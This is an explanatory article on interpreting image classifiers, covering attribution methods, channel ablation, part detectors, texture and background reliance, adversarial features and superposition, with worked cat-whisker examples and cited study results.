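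Activation × gradient can also overstate an input's contribution. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a ReLU neuron with a weight of 1 and a bias of −10. An input of 10.1 gives an output of 0.1. The slope there is 1, so activation × gradient gives the input a contribution of 10.1, about a hundred times the output.

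Integrated gradients, a method from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoids both errors by averaging the slope along a path. It starts from a baseline h′, such as all features at zero, and moves in a straight line to the actual activations h:

contribution of feature j = (h_j − h′_j) · ∫₀¹ ∂z/∂h_j (h′ + α(h − h′)) dα

The integral is the average slope as α goes from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the actual activations). For example, a logit might rise with a feature until both reach 1, and then stay flat. If the feature is at 2, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives a contribution of 1, which is how much the logit rose.

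This is an example of completeness, the general property that the contributions of all the features add up to z(h) − z(h′), the change in the logit from the baseline. Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since adding up the slopes along a path gives the total change. Sundararajan and colleagues defined the method for pixels, with a black image as the usual baseline, but the same formula works for a hidden layer.

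### Where the methods disagree

In the last hidden layer, all these methods give the same contributions if the baseline is zero. In earlier layers, the contributions can differ greatly between methods, as two small cases show. Both come from the papers on these methods, with whiskers and ears in place of the original variables.

In the first case, either feature is enough. The score is whiskers + ears, capped at 1, and both features are at 1. In the second case, both features are necessary because the score equals the smaller of the two. Whiskers are at 1 and ears are at 3. The score is 1 in both cases, and the baseline is zero.

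| Method | Either is enough: whiskers, ears | Both necessary: whiskers, ears |
|---|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Ablating one feature at a time | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

A feature's Shapley value, a measure from game theory, is the average change that the feature makes when the features are switched on one at a time, taken over every possible order.

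When either whiskers or ears are enough for the "cat" score, removing one changes nothing because the other is still there. Someone who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither matters, although removing both reduces the score to zero. When the score needs both, removing either one eliminates the whole score, so the two effects add up to twice the score. Integrated gradients gives the right total in each case, but in the second it assigns all the credit to whiskers, the scarcer feature, and none to ears. Shapley values split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of these two results is "somewhat subjective".

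They also proved that, among methods that follow a single path from the baseline, only integrated gradients treats interchangeable features equally. Shapley values average over many paths, so the proof doesn't rule them out. Later proofs derive the same formula from other assumptions, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that each fixes the kind of method and the path in advance.

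I think the disagreement is less troubling than it looks, because the methods measure different things.

Ablation measures how the "cat" score changes when one feature is removed and the rest stay, which is useful for someone planning to remove that feature. Integrated gradients divides the score among the features, so it is suited to explaining how the whole score came about.

Real networks have redundancy. *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023) found that many random subsets of the neurons in one layer of ResNet-50 do about as well as the full layer on a variety of tasks. The size of the effect depended on the task and on how the network had been trained. The study trained a new classifier on each subset, so, as with any probe, the result doesn't show that the network's own later layers could work without the other neurons.

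### Evidence from what is absent

A feature's contribution also depends on the baseline it is measured against. In the worked example, the wheel feature has an activation of 0, so it contributes nothing relative to a baseline of 0. But if its average activation across all photographs is 0.5 and that average is the baseline, the absence of wheels adds (0 − 0.5) × (−0.8) = 0.4 to the cat logit.

The absence of a feature also matters in real classifiers. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron as encoding the absence of something if adding that thing to the image lowers the neuron's activation. A neuron can do this with a negative weight from a detector for that thing and positive input from another source.

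To test whether parts of an image can suppress a channel, researchers took the 100 images that most activated each channel in the last layer of ResNet-50 before the classifier, and pasted a small patch into a corner of each. Random patches barely changed the average activation, from 0.18 to 0.16, while patches chosen because they suppressed the channel lowered it to 0.03. The channels that mattered for a class often responded to parts of that class and were suppressed by parts of similar classes. For example, one channel responded to Border Collies and was suppressed by patches of Leonbergers, another dog breed.

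The usual methods miss this kind of evidence because a photograph of a Border Collie contains no Leonberger to assign a contribution to. Hesse and colleagues therefore also calculate contributions to a class on images of other classes. For example, a floppy ear in a photograph of a dog could contribute negatively to "cat".

The difference mattered in practice when they trained a network to tell benign from malignant skin lesions. Every benign training image contained a colourful patch, and no malignant one did. When they reversed this pattern in the test images, the network was right only 2 percent of the time. Penalising the patch's contribution to "benign" during training raised its accuracy to 41 percent, and also penalising the patch's contribution to "malignant" raised it to 59 percent. The first penalty alone had evidently not stopped the network from treating a missing patch as a sign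 of malignancy.

### Removing the features behind one class

Ablation in a trained network can show whether a class depends on a few recognisable features. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed single channels from a version of AlexNet that recognises 365 kinds of place. Removing a channel that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Such concentrated losses explain why earlier research had found that removing highly selective neurons does little harm to overall accuracy. Even a 50-point drop in one class lowers the average over 365 classes by only about 0.14 points.

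Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, combined ablation with an automatic way of labelling channels. They studied the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, another network trained on the 365 kinds of place. For each channel, they marked the positions where its activation was in its top 1 percent. A separate network marked where each of 1,825 concepts appeared in the same images, including objects, parts, materials and colours. The match between a channel and a concept is the intersection over union:

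IoU = area where both are present / area where at least one is present

If a channel's strongest responses cover 100 positions, whiskers cover 60, and the two share 40, the IoU is 40 / 120, or 33 percent. The team labelled each channel with its best-matching concept and counted the match if the IoU was at least 4 percent. By this standard, the layer had detectors for 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

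A threshold of 4 percent is low, and the network that marked the concepts made many mistakes. Still, a separate test supported some of the labels. One channel matched airplanes with an IoU of only 9 percent, but on a different collection of photographs it distinguished airplanes from other objects with 85.6 percent accuracy (guessing would give 50). The labels used to train the channel's network included "airfield" and "runway", but not "airplane".

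Bau and colleagues then measured how much each channel mattered for one class, "ski resort", by removing the channels one at a time. The four whose removal did the most damage were labelled snow, mountain, house and tree. The table shows what happened when they removed several channels at once. In the ski-resort test, the network has to tell ski resorts from all other places, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The test of all classes has 365 possible answers, which lowers that figure to 0.27 percent.

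| Channels removed | Ski-resort accuracy | Accuracy on all classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing 20 channels left the network barely able to recognise ski resorts but had almost no effect on its accuracy for other classes, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. The team ranked the channels on training images and measured accuracy on different ones, so they did not simply pick the channels that happened to matter in the test. The same pattern held on average across all 365 classes: removing the 20 most important channels for a class left its accuracy at 53.0 percent, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 percent.

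Deliberately misleading images affected the same channels. The team altered a photograph of a ski resort so that the network answered "bedroom", though people could not see the change. Activations fell in the channels for snow, mountains, houses and trees. They rose in channels for beds, heads and sofas, although the photograph contained none of these in the places where the channels responded.

Like any ranking based on single ablations, this one underrates channels that can stand in for each other, because removing either one alone has little effect. Zhou, Sun and colleagues partly avoided this by measuring the effects again after each removal, since the second channel of such a pair starts to matter once the first is gone. Removing five channels this way lowered a class's accuracy by about 28 percentage points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random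 channels had almost no effect.

### Active features that count against the answer

Ablating every channel separately takes a long time. Looking for the most active features would be faster, but it works only if those features are the ones behind the answer. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) tested whether they are in ResNet-50 in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*. For each of 50,000 photographs, they calculated how much every channel in a range of layers contributed to the logit of the network's top answer. They used a version of integrated gradients that follows the hidden activations as the input changes from a baseline to the real photograph, then added up each channel's contributions over all positions.

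Activations can't be negative after a ReLU, but a channel's contribution to a logit can be, so a highly active channel can still lower the logit of the answer the network gives. In the early layers, channels that strongly raised this logit at some positions also tended to strongly lower it at others. In later layers, these two effects were less closely related, and more channels either mainly raised the logit or mainly lowered it.

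Contributions were also sparser than activations in every layer they measured, meaning that fewer channels accounted for most of the total. Their measure, the Hoyer index, compares the sum of the absolute values with the square root of the sum of squares. For n numbers x₁ to x_n,

sparsity = (√n − (Σ|x_i|) / √(Σx_i²)) / (√n − 1)

Sparsity is 0 if all the numbers are equally large and 1 if only one is nonzero. In the worked example, the five activations have a sparsity of 0.33, and their contributions to "cat" have 0.51. The contributions are sparser because fur and paws, though clearly active, have small weights, so most of the total comes from whiskers and ears.

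The team next looked for groups of channels that contribute together. They trained one sparse autoencoder on the positive contributions and another on the activations, then picked the group from each autoencoder that best tracked each class. If contributions are a better guide than activations to what the network uses, removing a group chosen by contribution should damage its class more, and other classes less, than removing a group chosen by activation.

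Removing 2 percent of a layer's channels, selected for the class "black widow" (a spider), greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. With only the selected channels kept, the network could recognise little besides black widows. In tests across the 1,000 classes, groups chosen by contribution were more effective than groups chosen by activation, and fewer channels were enough to disable a class. The method also worked for dogs in general, a category that isn't on the network's list of answers. Removing a combined group of dog channels from the later layers left the network unable to classify dogs of any breed, with little effect on other classes.

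Unlike Bau and colleagues, Melander and colleagues used the same photographs to choose their groups and to test them, which may make the effects look somewhat larger than they are. This applies to both kinds of group, though, so it doesn't easily explain why one did better than the other. A second limitation is that features like fur can contribute to the top logit while also raising the runner-up. The team repeated part of the analysis using the difference between the top two logits and found similar sparsity, but didn't report ablations for that version.

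In a vision transformer, contributions still had an advantage, but ablations were less effective overall. In the deeper half of the model, removing the residual-stream features that were most active for a class hurt other classes more than the class itself, so some of the features that best indicated a class seemed to work against it. These tests used only ten images per class, and Melander and colleagues suspect that summing each feature over all the patches, as they had done for channels, may not suit how transformers organise their computation.

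## Do real classifiers detect and rely on whiskers and paws?

The worked example assumed that the classifier had a paw detector. A real network may not have one, or may have one and still base its answer on something else, such as the texture of the fur or the sofa behind the cat.

### Looking for paws in AlexNet

Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, searched a version of AlexNet trained to detect objects for detectors of 105 parts of 16 kinds of object. They used PASCAL-Part, a collection of photographs in which people have marked the parts of each object. They drew a box on the image wherever a channel's activation peaked, and counted the box as correct if its IoU with a marked part (the area the two share divided by the total area they cover) was at least 40 percent.

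The team designed the test to favor the channels. They showed the network only the area around the object, to avoid false alarms from the rest of the photograph, and they used photographs from its own training. Each activation in layer 5, the last convolutional layer, depends on most of the object, which is far too large an area for an ear or a paw, so they fitted a correction that moved and resized the box for each pair of channel and part. They also searched for the best combination of channels for each part, since a single channel might respond to only some views of it. The search started with 200 candidate combinations, then mixed and randomly altered the better ones for 100 rounds.

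The score is average precision. A detector's boxes are ranked by activation, and the precision at each correct box is the share of boxes up to that point that are correct. The score is the average of these values over all the marked parts, with a part that no box finds counted as zero. For example, if the photographs contain two paws and a detector's first three boxes are right, wrong and right, the precision is 1 at the first paw and 2/3 at the second, so the average precision is about 83 percent.

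The table gives the scores of the best combinations for cats, in percent.

| Part | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 16.8 | 21.2 | 36.6 | 45.6 | 59.1 |
| Ear | 2.5 | 4.7 | 10.6 | 15.8 | 20.3 |
| Tail | 1.0 | 2.7 | 4.9 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| Eye | 0.6 | 12.0 | 10.8 | 4.3 | 5.6 |
| Paw | 0.7 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.4 |

The team counted a part as found if the best layer-5 combination scored above 30, a threshold they call "rather generous". By this standard, AlexNet had detectors for 34 of the 105 parts. Of the five cat parts in the table, only the head passed. The best paw detector combined 16 channels but scored only 3.4. Eyes were easiest to find in layer 2, perhaps because detecting a small dark circle takes little computation and later layers merge it with the rest of the face.

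The study published no score for cat whiskers, and it left out parts that averaged 15 pixels or less. It therefore neither supports nor contradicts the whisker label on channel 372 of InceptionV1.

A part can get a low score even when some channels respond to it. When the team ignored false alarms, 71 of the 105 parts had a combination that found more than half of the examples. Many channels evidently respond to both a part and other things. One responded to paws in photographs of cats, legs in photographs of cows, and wheels in photographs of cars.

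The best single channel in layer 5 averaged 19.0 over all the parts with the box correction and 6.1 without it. Combining channels raised the average to 24.2.

### Why heads and not paws

The marked parts don't cover everything a channel might respond to, so Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also asked people to label the channels. For each of the 256 channels in layer 5 and each kind of object, an annotator looked at the ten photographs that activated the channel most. If at least seven showed the same thing in the highlighted area, the annotator named it. On average, 7 percent of the channels matched a part of the object and 3 percent matched a background such as grass. Another 10 percent matched something else, such as a colour, a texture or a piece of a part. Most matched nothing the annotators could name.

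This count gives every channel equal weight, although many of them hardly affect the answer. The team therefore removed the channels one at a time and measured how much the score for the correct class fell. Only about nine channels per class had an effect distinguishable from noise. Removing those nine together lowered the average score from 69.2 to 20.6, while removing the other 247 or so lowered it to 40.4. Of these influential channels, 40 percent matched a part, compared with 7 percent of all channels. For cats, most of these channels responded to parts of the head.

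AlexNet has few part detectors, but it relies on them heavily. This may explain why earlier researchers had the impression that part detectors were everywhere, since people tend to look at the channels that matter most.

Large parts were easier to detect than small ones, with a correlation of 0.7 between a part's size and its detection score. Some small parts also did well, such as bicycle wheels, which take up only about 20 percent of the object but scored around 60. To see whether such parts are especially useful for recognition, the team blacked out each part in the photographs and measured the drop in the class score. Parts that caused a larger drop also tended to have better detectors, with a correlation of 0.65.

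One would expect this, because training strengthens whatever raises the score of the right answer. A cat's head is large and visible in most photographs, since people often photograph pets close up. Paws are small, often out of the frame, and similar to a dog's.

The test probably exaggerates the effect of size. A box that is ten pixels off can miss a paw completely but still cover most of a head. Blacking out a large part also removes more of the image and leaves a conspicuous black shape. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) shows that such a shape can mislead a classifier. In a picture of a web without a spider, a classifier correctly labelled the patches "spider web". When the researchers added the mask they had used to cover a spider in the original photograph, the classifier relabelled the patches around it "garden spider".

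How well the part detectors worked also depended on the network and its task. VGG-16, a deeper network, averaged 26.1 over all the parts, slightly above AlexNet's 24.2. A version of AlexNet trained to recognise places averaged only 18.1, presumably because detecting the parts of a cat is of little use for recognising places such as beaches.

### Parts in current vision models

AlexNet dates from 2012, and current vision transformers differ from it in design and training. Kim, Kim and colleagues examined features in the later layers of three transformers by hand and found that many respond to parts and objects. The match with parts was less clear in *AtomEx* (2026), which divided the evidence in a vision transformer into groups and compared them with outlines of the parts in photographs of beagles. Several groups fell on the head, but none corresponded to one marked part.

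*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) made a similar comparison for birds, using an algorithm that divides a transformer's representation of the bird into parts. It measured agreement with 15 marked points on the body by normalised mutual information, which is 0 for unrelated divisions and 100 for identical ones. Dividing the bird directly into 16 parts scored 60.4, while finding a few large parts first and then subdividing them scored 68.6. The match with anatomy is substantial but incomplete, and it depends on how the algorithm divides the bird. These results concern regions of the image, so they don't show that any single feature reliably detects beaks or paws.

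Some vision transformers also represent which parts belong together. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* that the activations of two patches encode whether both belong to the same object. Removing this signal made the models worse at later tasks, so they use it. According to *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026), the signal weakens with the distance between the patches, so a model might link whiskers to a nose more reliably than to a back paw. The signal is about as strong in CLIP as in models trained with the DINO method, but close to chance in a masked autoencoder.

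### The cat with elephant skin

Even a network with good part detectors might recognise cats mainly by their fur. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, using images whose shape and texture come from different objects. In the best-known example, an algorithm replaced the texture in a photograph of a cat with elephant skin but kept the cat's outlines. ResNet-50 classified the original photograph as a tabby cat with 71.1 percent probability, and the altered image as an Indian elephant with 63.9 percent.

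The full test had 1,280 such images from 16 categories, made from objects and textures that four networks had all classified correctly. When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9 percent of the time. The networks' answers matched the texture more often, at 77.9 percent for ResNet-50, 82.8 for VGG-16, 57.1 for AlexNet and 68.8 for GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1). A network can therefore contain a whisker channel, curve detectors and a circuit for dog heads and still tend to follow texture when it conflicts with shape.

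The preference for texture came at least partly from the training images. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class, and trained a new ResNet-50 on them. Its answers matched the shape 81 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for the ResNet-50 trained on the original photographs.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the conclusion. They point out that the borrowed textures also carried colours and pieces of outline, and that the algorithm spread them over the background as well as the object, which gave the texture far more area than the shape. Participants answered by clicking on icons of object outlines, which may have steered them towards shape. More fundamentally, the test shows which cue a network follows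 when two conflict. In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the fur and the shape both indicate a cat, and a network might depend on both.

Their own test therefore removed one kind of information at a time. They cut each image into a grid of squares and shuffled the squares. A 3×3 grid destroys the overall shape but leaves squares about 75 pixels wide, large enough to hold a whole ear or eye. A 6×6 grid, with squares about 37 pixels wide, also breaks up many parts. They also used a smoothing filter to reduce texture while keeping strong edges, and converted images to greyscale to remove colour. The table gives the remaining accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy on the original images.

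| | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ViT, a vision transformer | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| CLIP | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

Breaking up the parts hurt the performance of the older kind of ResNet-50 far more than the other changes did. Smoothing away texture hurt it about as much as rearranging large pieces of the object. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape. This fits the idea of part detectors much better than the result for the cat with elephant skin does. Modern training made the same architecture far less dependent on intact local shapes, and CLIP's results were close to those of people.

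The test also has weaknesses. By the team's measurements, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, so the 80 percent doesn't show how well the network would do with no texture. Shuffling creates artificial edges between the squares. The team mostly chose photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence, and these may contain more redundant evidence than usual. Whiskers are difficult for any such test because a single whisker is a line, but a bunch of them is close to a texture.

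*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a more basic problem with the original images: many are hard to recognise at all. When convolutional networks could choose from all their classes, they named the correct shape on only 4 percent of the images and the correct texture on 21 percent. The usual score doesn't show this because it is a ratio, so a network that recognises 8 percent of shapes and 2 percent of textures scores the same as one that recognises 80 and 20 percent.

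The replacement test uses separate images of clean shapes and clean textures, taken from classes that people recognise easily by one or the other, such as hourglasses and strawberries. Each image's score is 1 divided by the position of the correct class in the network's ranking of all its answers. The network's preference for texture is its average texture score divided by the sum of its average shape and texture scores. ResNet-50 scored 0.49, which is almost no preference, compared with 0.77 on the older images. Among versions of ResNet-50 trained in different ways, the more accurate ones tended to be better at recognising both shapes and textures.

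These results show that "it recognised the fur" is too simple an explanation, even for the older networks, but they don't establish that the networks recognise a whole cat. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2025) measured how sensitive 86 networks are to the arrangement of an object's pieces. Neither a network's accuracy on ImageNet nor its reliance on shape over texture fully explained this sensitivity. A network can therefore rely more on shape than on texture and still be largely insensitive to how the ears, eyes and whiskers fit together.

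### Classifiers that use only small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built classifiers that cannot take the arrangement of an image's parts into account. They changed ResNet-50 so that each activation before the final sum depends on only a small square of the image. The resulting networks, called BagNets, calculate a score for every class from each square and average the scores over the image, much as in the heat maps of Zhou, Khosla and colleagues. Because each score depends on one square alone, moving the squares around doesn't change the answer. A BagNet would also give a higher bicycle score to five loose wheels than to a photograph of a real bicycle.

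BagNets using squares of 17×17 pixels put the right class among their top five answers for 80.5 percent of ImageNet photographs, about as often as AlexNet. With 33×33 pixels they did so for 87.6 percent, compared with 92.9 percent for an ordinary ResNet-50. A square of 33×33 pixels might hold an eye or some whiskers, but rarely a whole cat. Most ImageNet photographs therefore contain enough evidence in small pieces for a classifier to get the right class into its top five without combining the pieces into a whole object.

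The pieces aren't always parts of the object. BagNets often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers often hold up their catch for the camera. They recognised book covers mainly by their text, and so confused them with T-shirts that had writing on them. Someone who saw only that the classifier had labelled the tench correctly would probably assume that it had detected a fish.

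This shows what small patches make possible, but ordinary networks could still work differently. Brendel and Bethge tested them for similarities to BagNets in several ways. In a BagNet, masking several areas that are far enough apart lowers the logit by the sum of the drops from masking each one alone. This was nearly true of VGG-16 for areas more than about 30 pixels apart, but less true of deeper, more accurate networks. When an algorithm scrambled the photographs into textures, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 percent, although people found the scrambled images much harder to recognize. So VGG-16 resembles BagNets more closely than the better networks that came after it do.

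The statement that a network "saw whiskers" in a cat image could therefore be true in a very limited sense. The network could add evidence from a patch of whiskers to evidence from a patch of fur, whether or not there was a face between them.

### Patterns that people cannot see

Classifiers may also rely on patterns that, unlike fingers, people can't see. An adversarial example is an image changed too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a network give a different answer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that such changes often work because they alter patterns that really do help to predict the class.

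They define this with a feature f, scaled so that its average is zero, and a label y that is +1 for a cat and −1 for anything else. The feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

E[y · f(x)] > 0

where E means the average over all images. It is robust if this still holds after the worst small change δ to each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

For example, the worst small changes might lower a whisker feature's average from 0.8 to 0.7, and a faint pixel pattern's average from 0.3 to −0.7. Both features help on ordinary photographs, but only the whisker feature is robust. Training to reduce ordinary errors favours features only by how well they predict the label, whether or not they are robust. As Ilyas and colleagues put it, "a tail" or "ears" are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature.

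Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. They altered each training image imperceptibly so that a trained network gave a wrong answer, then changed the label to match that answer. A picture that plainly showed a cat might now have the label "deer". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
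|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, wrong label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, same wrong label for the whole class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The training labels looked wrong to people, yet the new networks scored far above the 10 percent expected from guessing on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most convincing evidence, because if every cat in the training images is labelled "deer", a network that relied on visible ears and whiskers would learn to call cats deer and would fail the test. A network could learn to recognise real cats only from the faint patterns added to pictures of something else. The random version is slightly weaker evidence, because the alterations may carry a little visible information about the new class.

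Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with similar results, but they also found adversarial examples of a different kind. They trained four more copies of each network from different random starting weights and checked whether the altered images changed the copies' answers too. If so, the alteration had probably affected a pattern in the data that all the copies had learned; otherwise, it had exploited a quirk of one network. Many of the successful attacks with very small changes exploited quirks, while larger changes mostly affected shared patterns. Slightly rotating, cropping or recolouring images designed to fool only one network restored the original answer about 86 percent of the time.

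Another objection is that a feature may need to do more than predict labels to count as real. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) made training images that contained mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, and used them to train networks by several methods. They divided each network's accuracy by that of a network trained in the same way on ordinary images. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, this ratio was 0.645 for non-robust features when networks learned from labels. With contrastive learning, in which networks learn to match altered versions of the same image, the ratio was only 0.074 for non-robust features, compared with 0.775 for robust ones. Li, Wang and colleagues see the non-robust features as shortcuts that are useful mainly for one kind of training.

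That makes the patterns less fundamental, but a classifier trained on labels can still use them. An explanation that lists whiskers, ears and fur may be correct about all three and still omit part of the evidence the classifier used. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models depend on such patterns, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. Their experiment shows that a list of recognisable parts may be incomplete, but it doesn't show that ordinary networks don't use visible parts, so the conclusion is too strong if it means that every explanation in terms of parts is false.

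### The background as evidence

An object's surroundings also help predict its class. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and insect, and separated the objects from their backgrounds. Networks trained on backgrounds alone correctly classified about 40 to 50 percent of ordinary photographs, compared with 11 percent expected from guessing.

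Backgrounds therefore contain useful information. To find out whether ordinary classifiers use it, the team pasted objects onto new backgrounds, some from photographs of the same class and some from random classes. Pasting affects both sets equally, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of a misleading background. Networks trained on ImageNet were 6 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the random backgrounds. For 87.5 percent of the objects, at least one background made a network answer with the background's class.

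More recently, Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, cut 100 cats out of photographs and pasted them onto plain grey and onto eight kinds of background. Li did the same with dogs and six other kinds of object, and the classifiers had to choose among the eight kinds of object.

 The table shows how much accuracy changed relative to plain grey, in percentage points, averaged over 20 ImageNet classifiers.

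| Background | Cats | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Grass | −23.9 | +0.3 |
| Sea | −23.7 | +0.4 |
| Snow | −20.3 | +0.4 |
| Trees | −14.1 | −0.1 |
| Building | −13.5 | −2.1 |
| Clouds | −8.0 | +0.2 |
| Sky | −6.2 | −0.4 |
| Concrete wall | −2.0 | −1.6 |

The cats had the same whiskers, ears and paws in every row, so the background would have made no difference if the classifiers had relied only on those parts and detected them equally well everywhere. Grass did the most harm and a concrete wall the least. Unfamiliar surroundings could explain part of this if most training photographs show cats indoors, but not all of it, because sky and clouds did less harm than grass and few photographs show cats there either. A busy background may also make the outline and whiskers harder to detect.

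Dogs were almost unaffected, possibly because of how the test counts answers. It adds up the probabilities of all the ImageNet classes that belong to each kind of object, and dogs have far more classes than cats. A classifier that spreads its probability over many furry animals would therefore tend to answer "dog".

CLIP, which came close to people in the shuffling test, is also sensitive to backgrounds. *SwordBench* (2026) describes CounterAnimal, a test with photographs of 45 kinds of animal in both usual surroundings and unusual ones, such as polar bears on grass. CLIP models were much less accurate on the unusual photographs. However, *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) found that a gap in accuracy remained even when the backgrounds were replaced with grey and the images were cropped. Some of the unusual photographs must be harder for other reasons, perhaps the animal's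 pose or size, so the full gap overstates the effect of the background.

The effect also varies greatly between classes. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) tested several versions of CLIP on 33,000 images with varied backgrounds and found that mostly the same classes were sensitive to the background in each version. This suggests that the effect depends more on the classes and their photographs than on any one model. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* reports an extreme case. After the researchers covered the ball in basketball photographs, classifiers still detected evidence for "basketball" in the background of nearly every one, apparently because of the players and the court.

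Changing the training images can reduce this dependence on the background. When Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects with random backgrounds, it was 17.3 percentage points more accurate on such images than a network trained on the original photographs. It did somewhat worse on ordinary photographs, where the background is usually a reliable clue.

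## Why do features not match single neurons?

One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers label it 4e:55 because it is channel 55 in the layer mixed4e. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic.

Images that researchers optimised to excite neuron 4e:55 suggest that it does not detect something cats and cars share, such as a symmetrical front with two bright round spots. The images show the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with no common pattern that Olah and colleagues could identify. Cat legs are especially hard to explain by a shared pattern of this kind, as they have neither eyes nor a front.

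Polysemantic neurons make weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. A positive weight from 4e:55 to a later cat detector makes sense when the photograph shows a cat, but it also raises the detector's activation when the photograph shows a car, and other neurons then have to cancel that increase.

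A neuron can respond to several different things even when an earlier layer has already separated them. For example, a car detector in the layer mixed4c has positive weights for windows at the top of its template and wheels at the bottom, and it responds only to cars. The next layer has no equivalent neuron. Instead, the weights spread the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. This may let the network use fewer neurons, and later layers can still tell a car from a dog by the combination of active neurons, as long as the two rarely appear together.

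### How more features than neurons can fit

A network can store more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Two features don't interfere if their directions are perpendicular, meaning that their dot product (found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results) is zero. A layer of 500 neurons has room for only 500 mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

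Two random directions in a space with many dimensions are usually close to perpendicular. This is hard to picture because it isn't true in the two or three dimensions we can draw. The dot product of two random directions of length 1 in n dimensions typically has a size of about 1/√n. That is 0.71 in two dimensions but only 0.045 in 500, where the directions are typically within about 3 degrees of perpendicular.

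The overlap still has a cost. If each feature i has a direction wᵢ of length 1 and an activation xᵢ, then measuring the layer's activations along wᵢ gives

reading of feature i = xᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) xⱼ

where the sum runs over all the other features. This sum is the interference. With random directions in 500 dimensions, one other feature with an activation of 1 changes the reading by about 0.045, which is easy to ignore. A hundred such features change it by about 0.45, because random errors grow with the square root of their number. Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning that each is inactive on most inputs. Many useful features are sparse, since most parts of most photographs contain no whiskers, for example.

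### Five features in two dimensions

To find out whether training actually produces superposition, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks on made-up features. Each input is a list x of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list to a shorter one, h, and then tries to recover the original:

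h = Wx  
x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

The columns of W are the directions w₁, w₂, … that the network uses to represent the features. Training reduces the squared error between x and x′, with more weight on features that the researchers chose to treat as important.

In one experiment, the network had to store five features of differing importance in two numbers. When the features were always active, it gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80 percent of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

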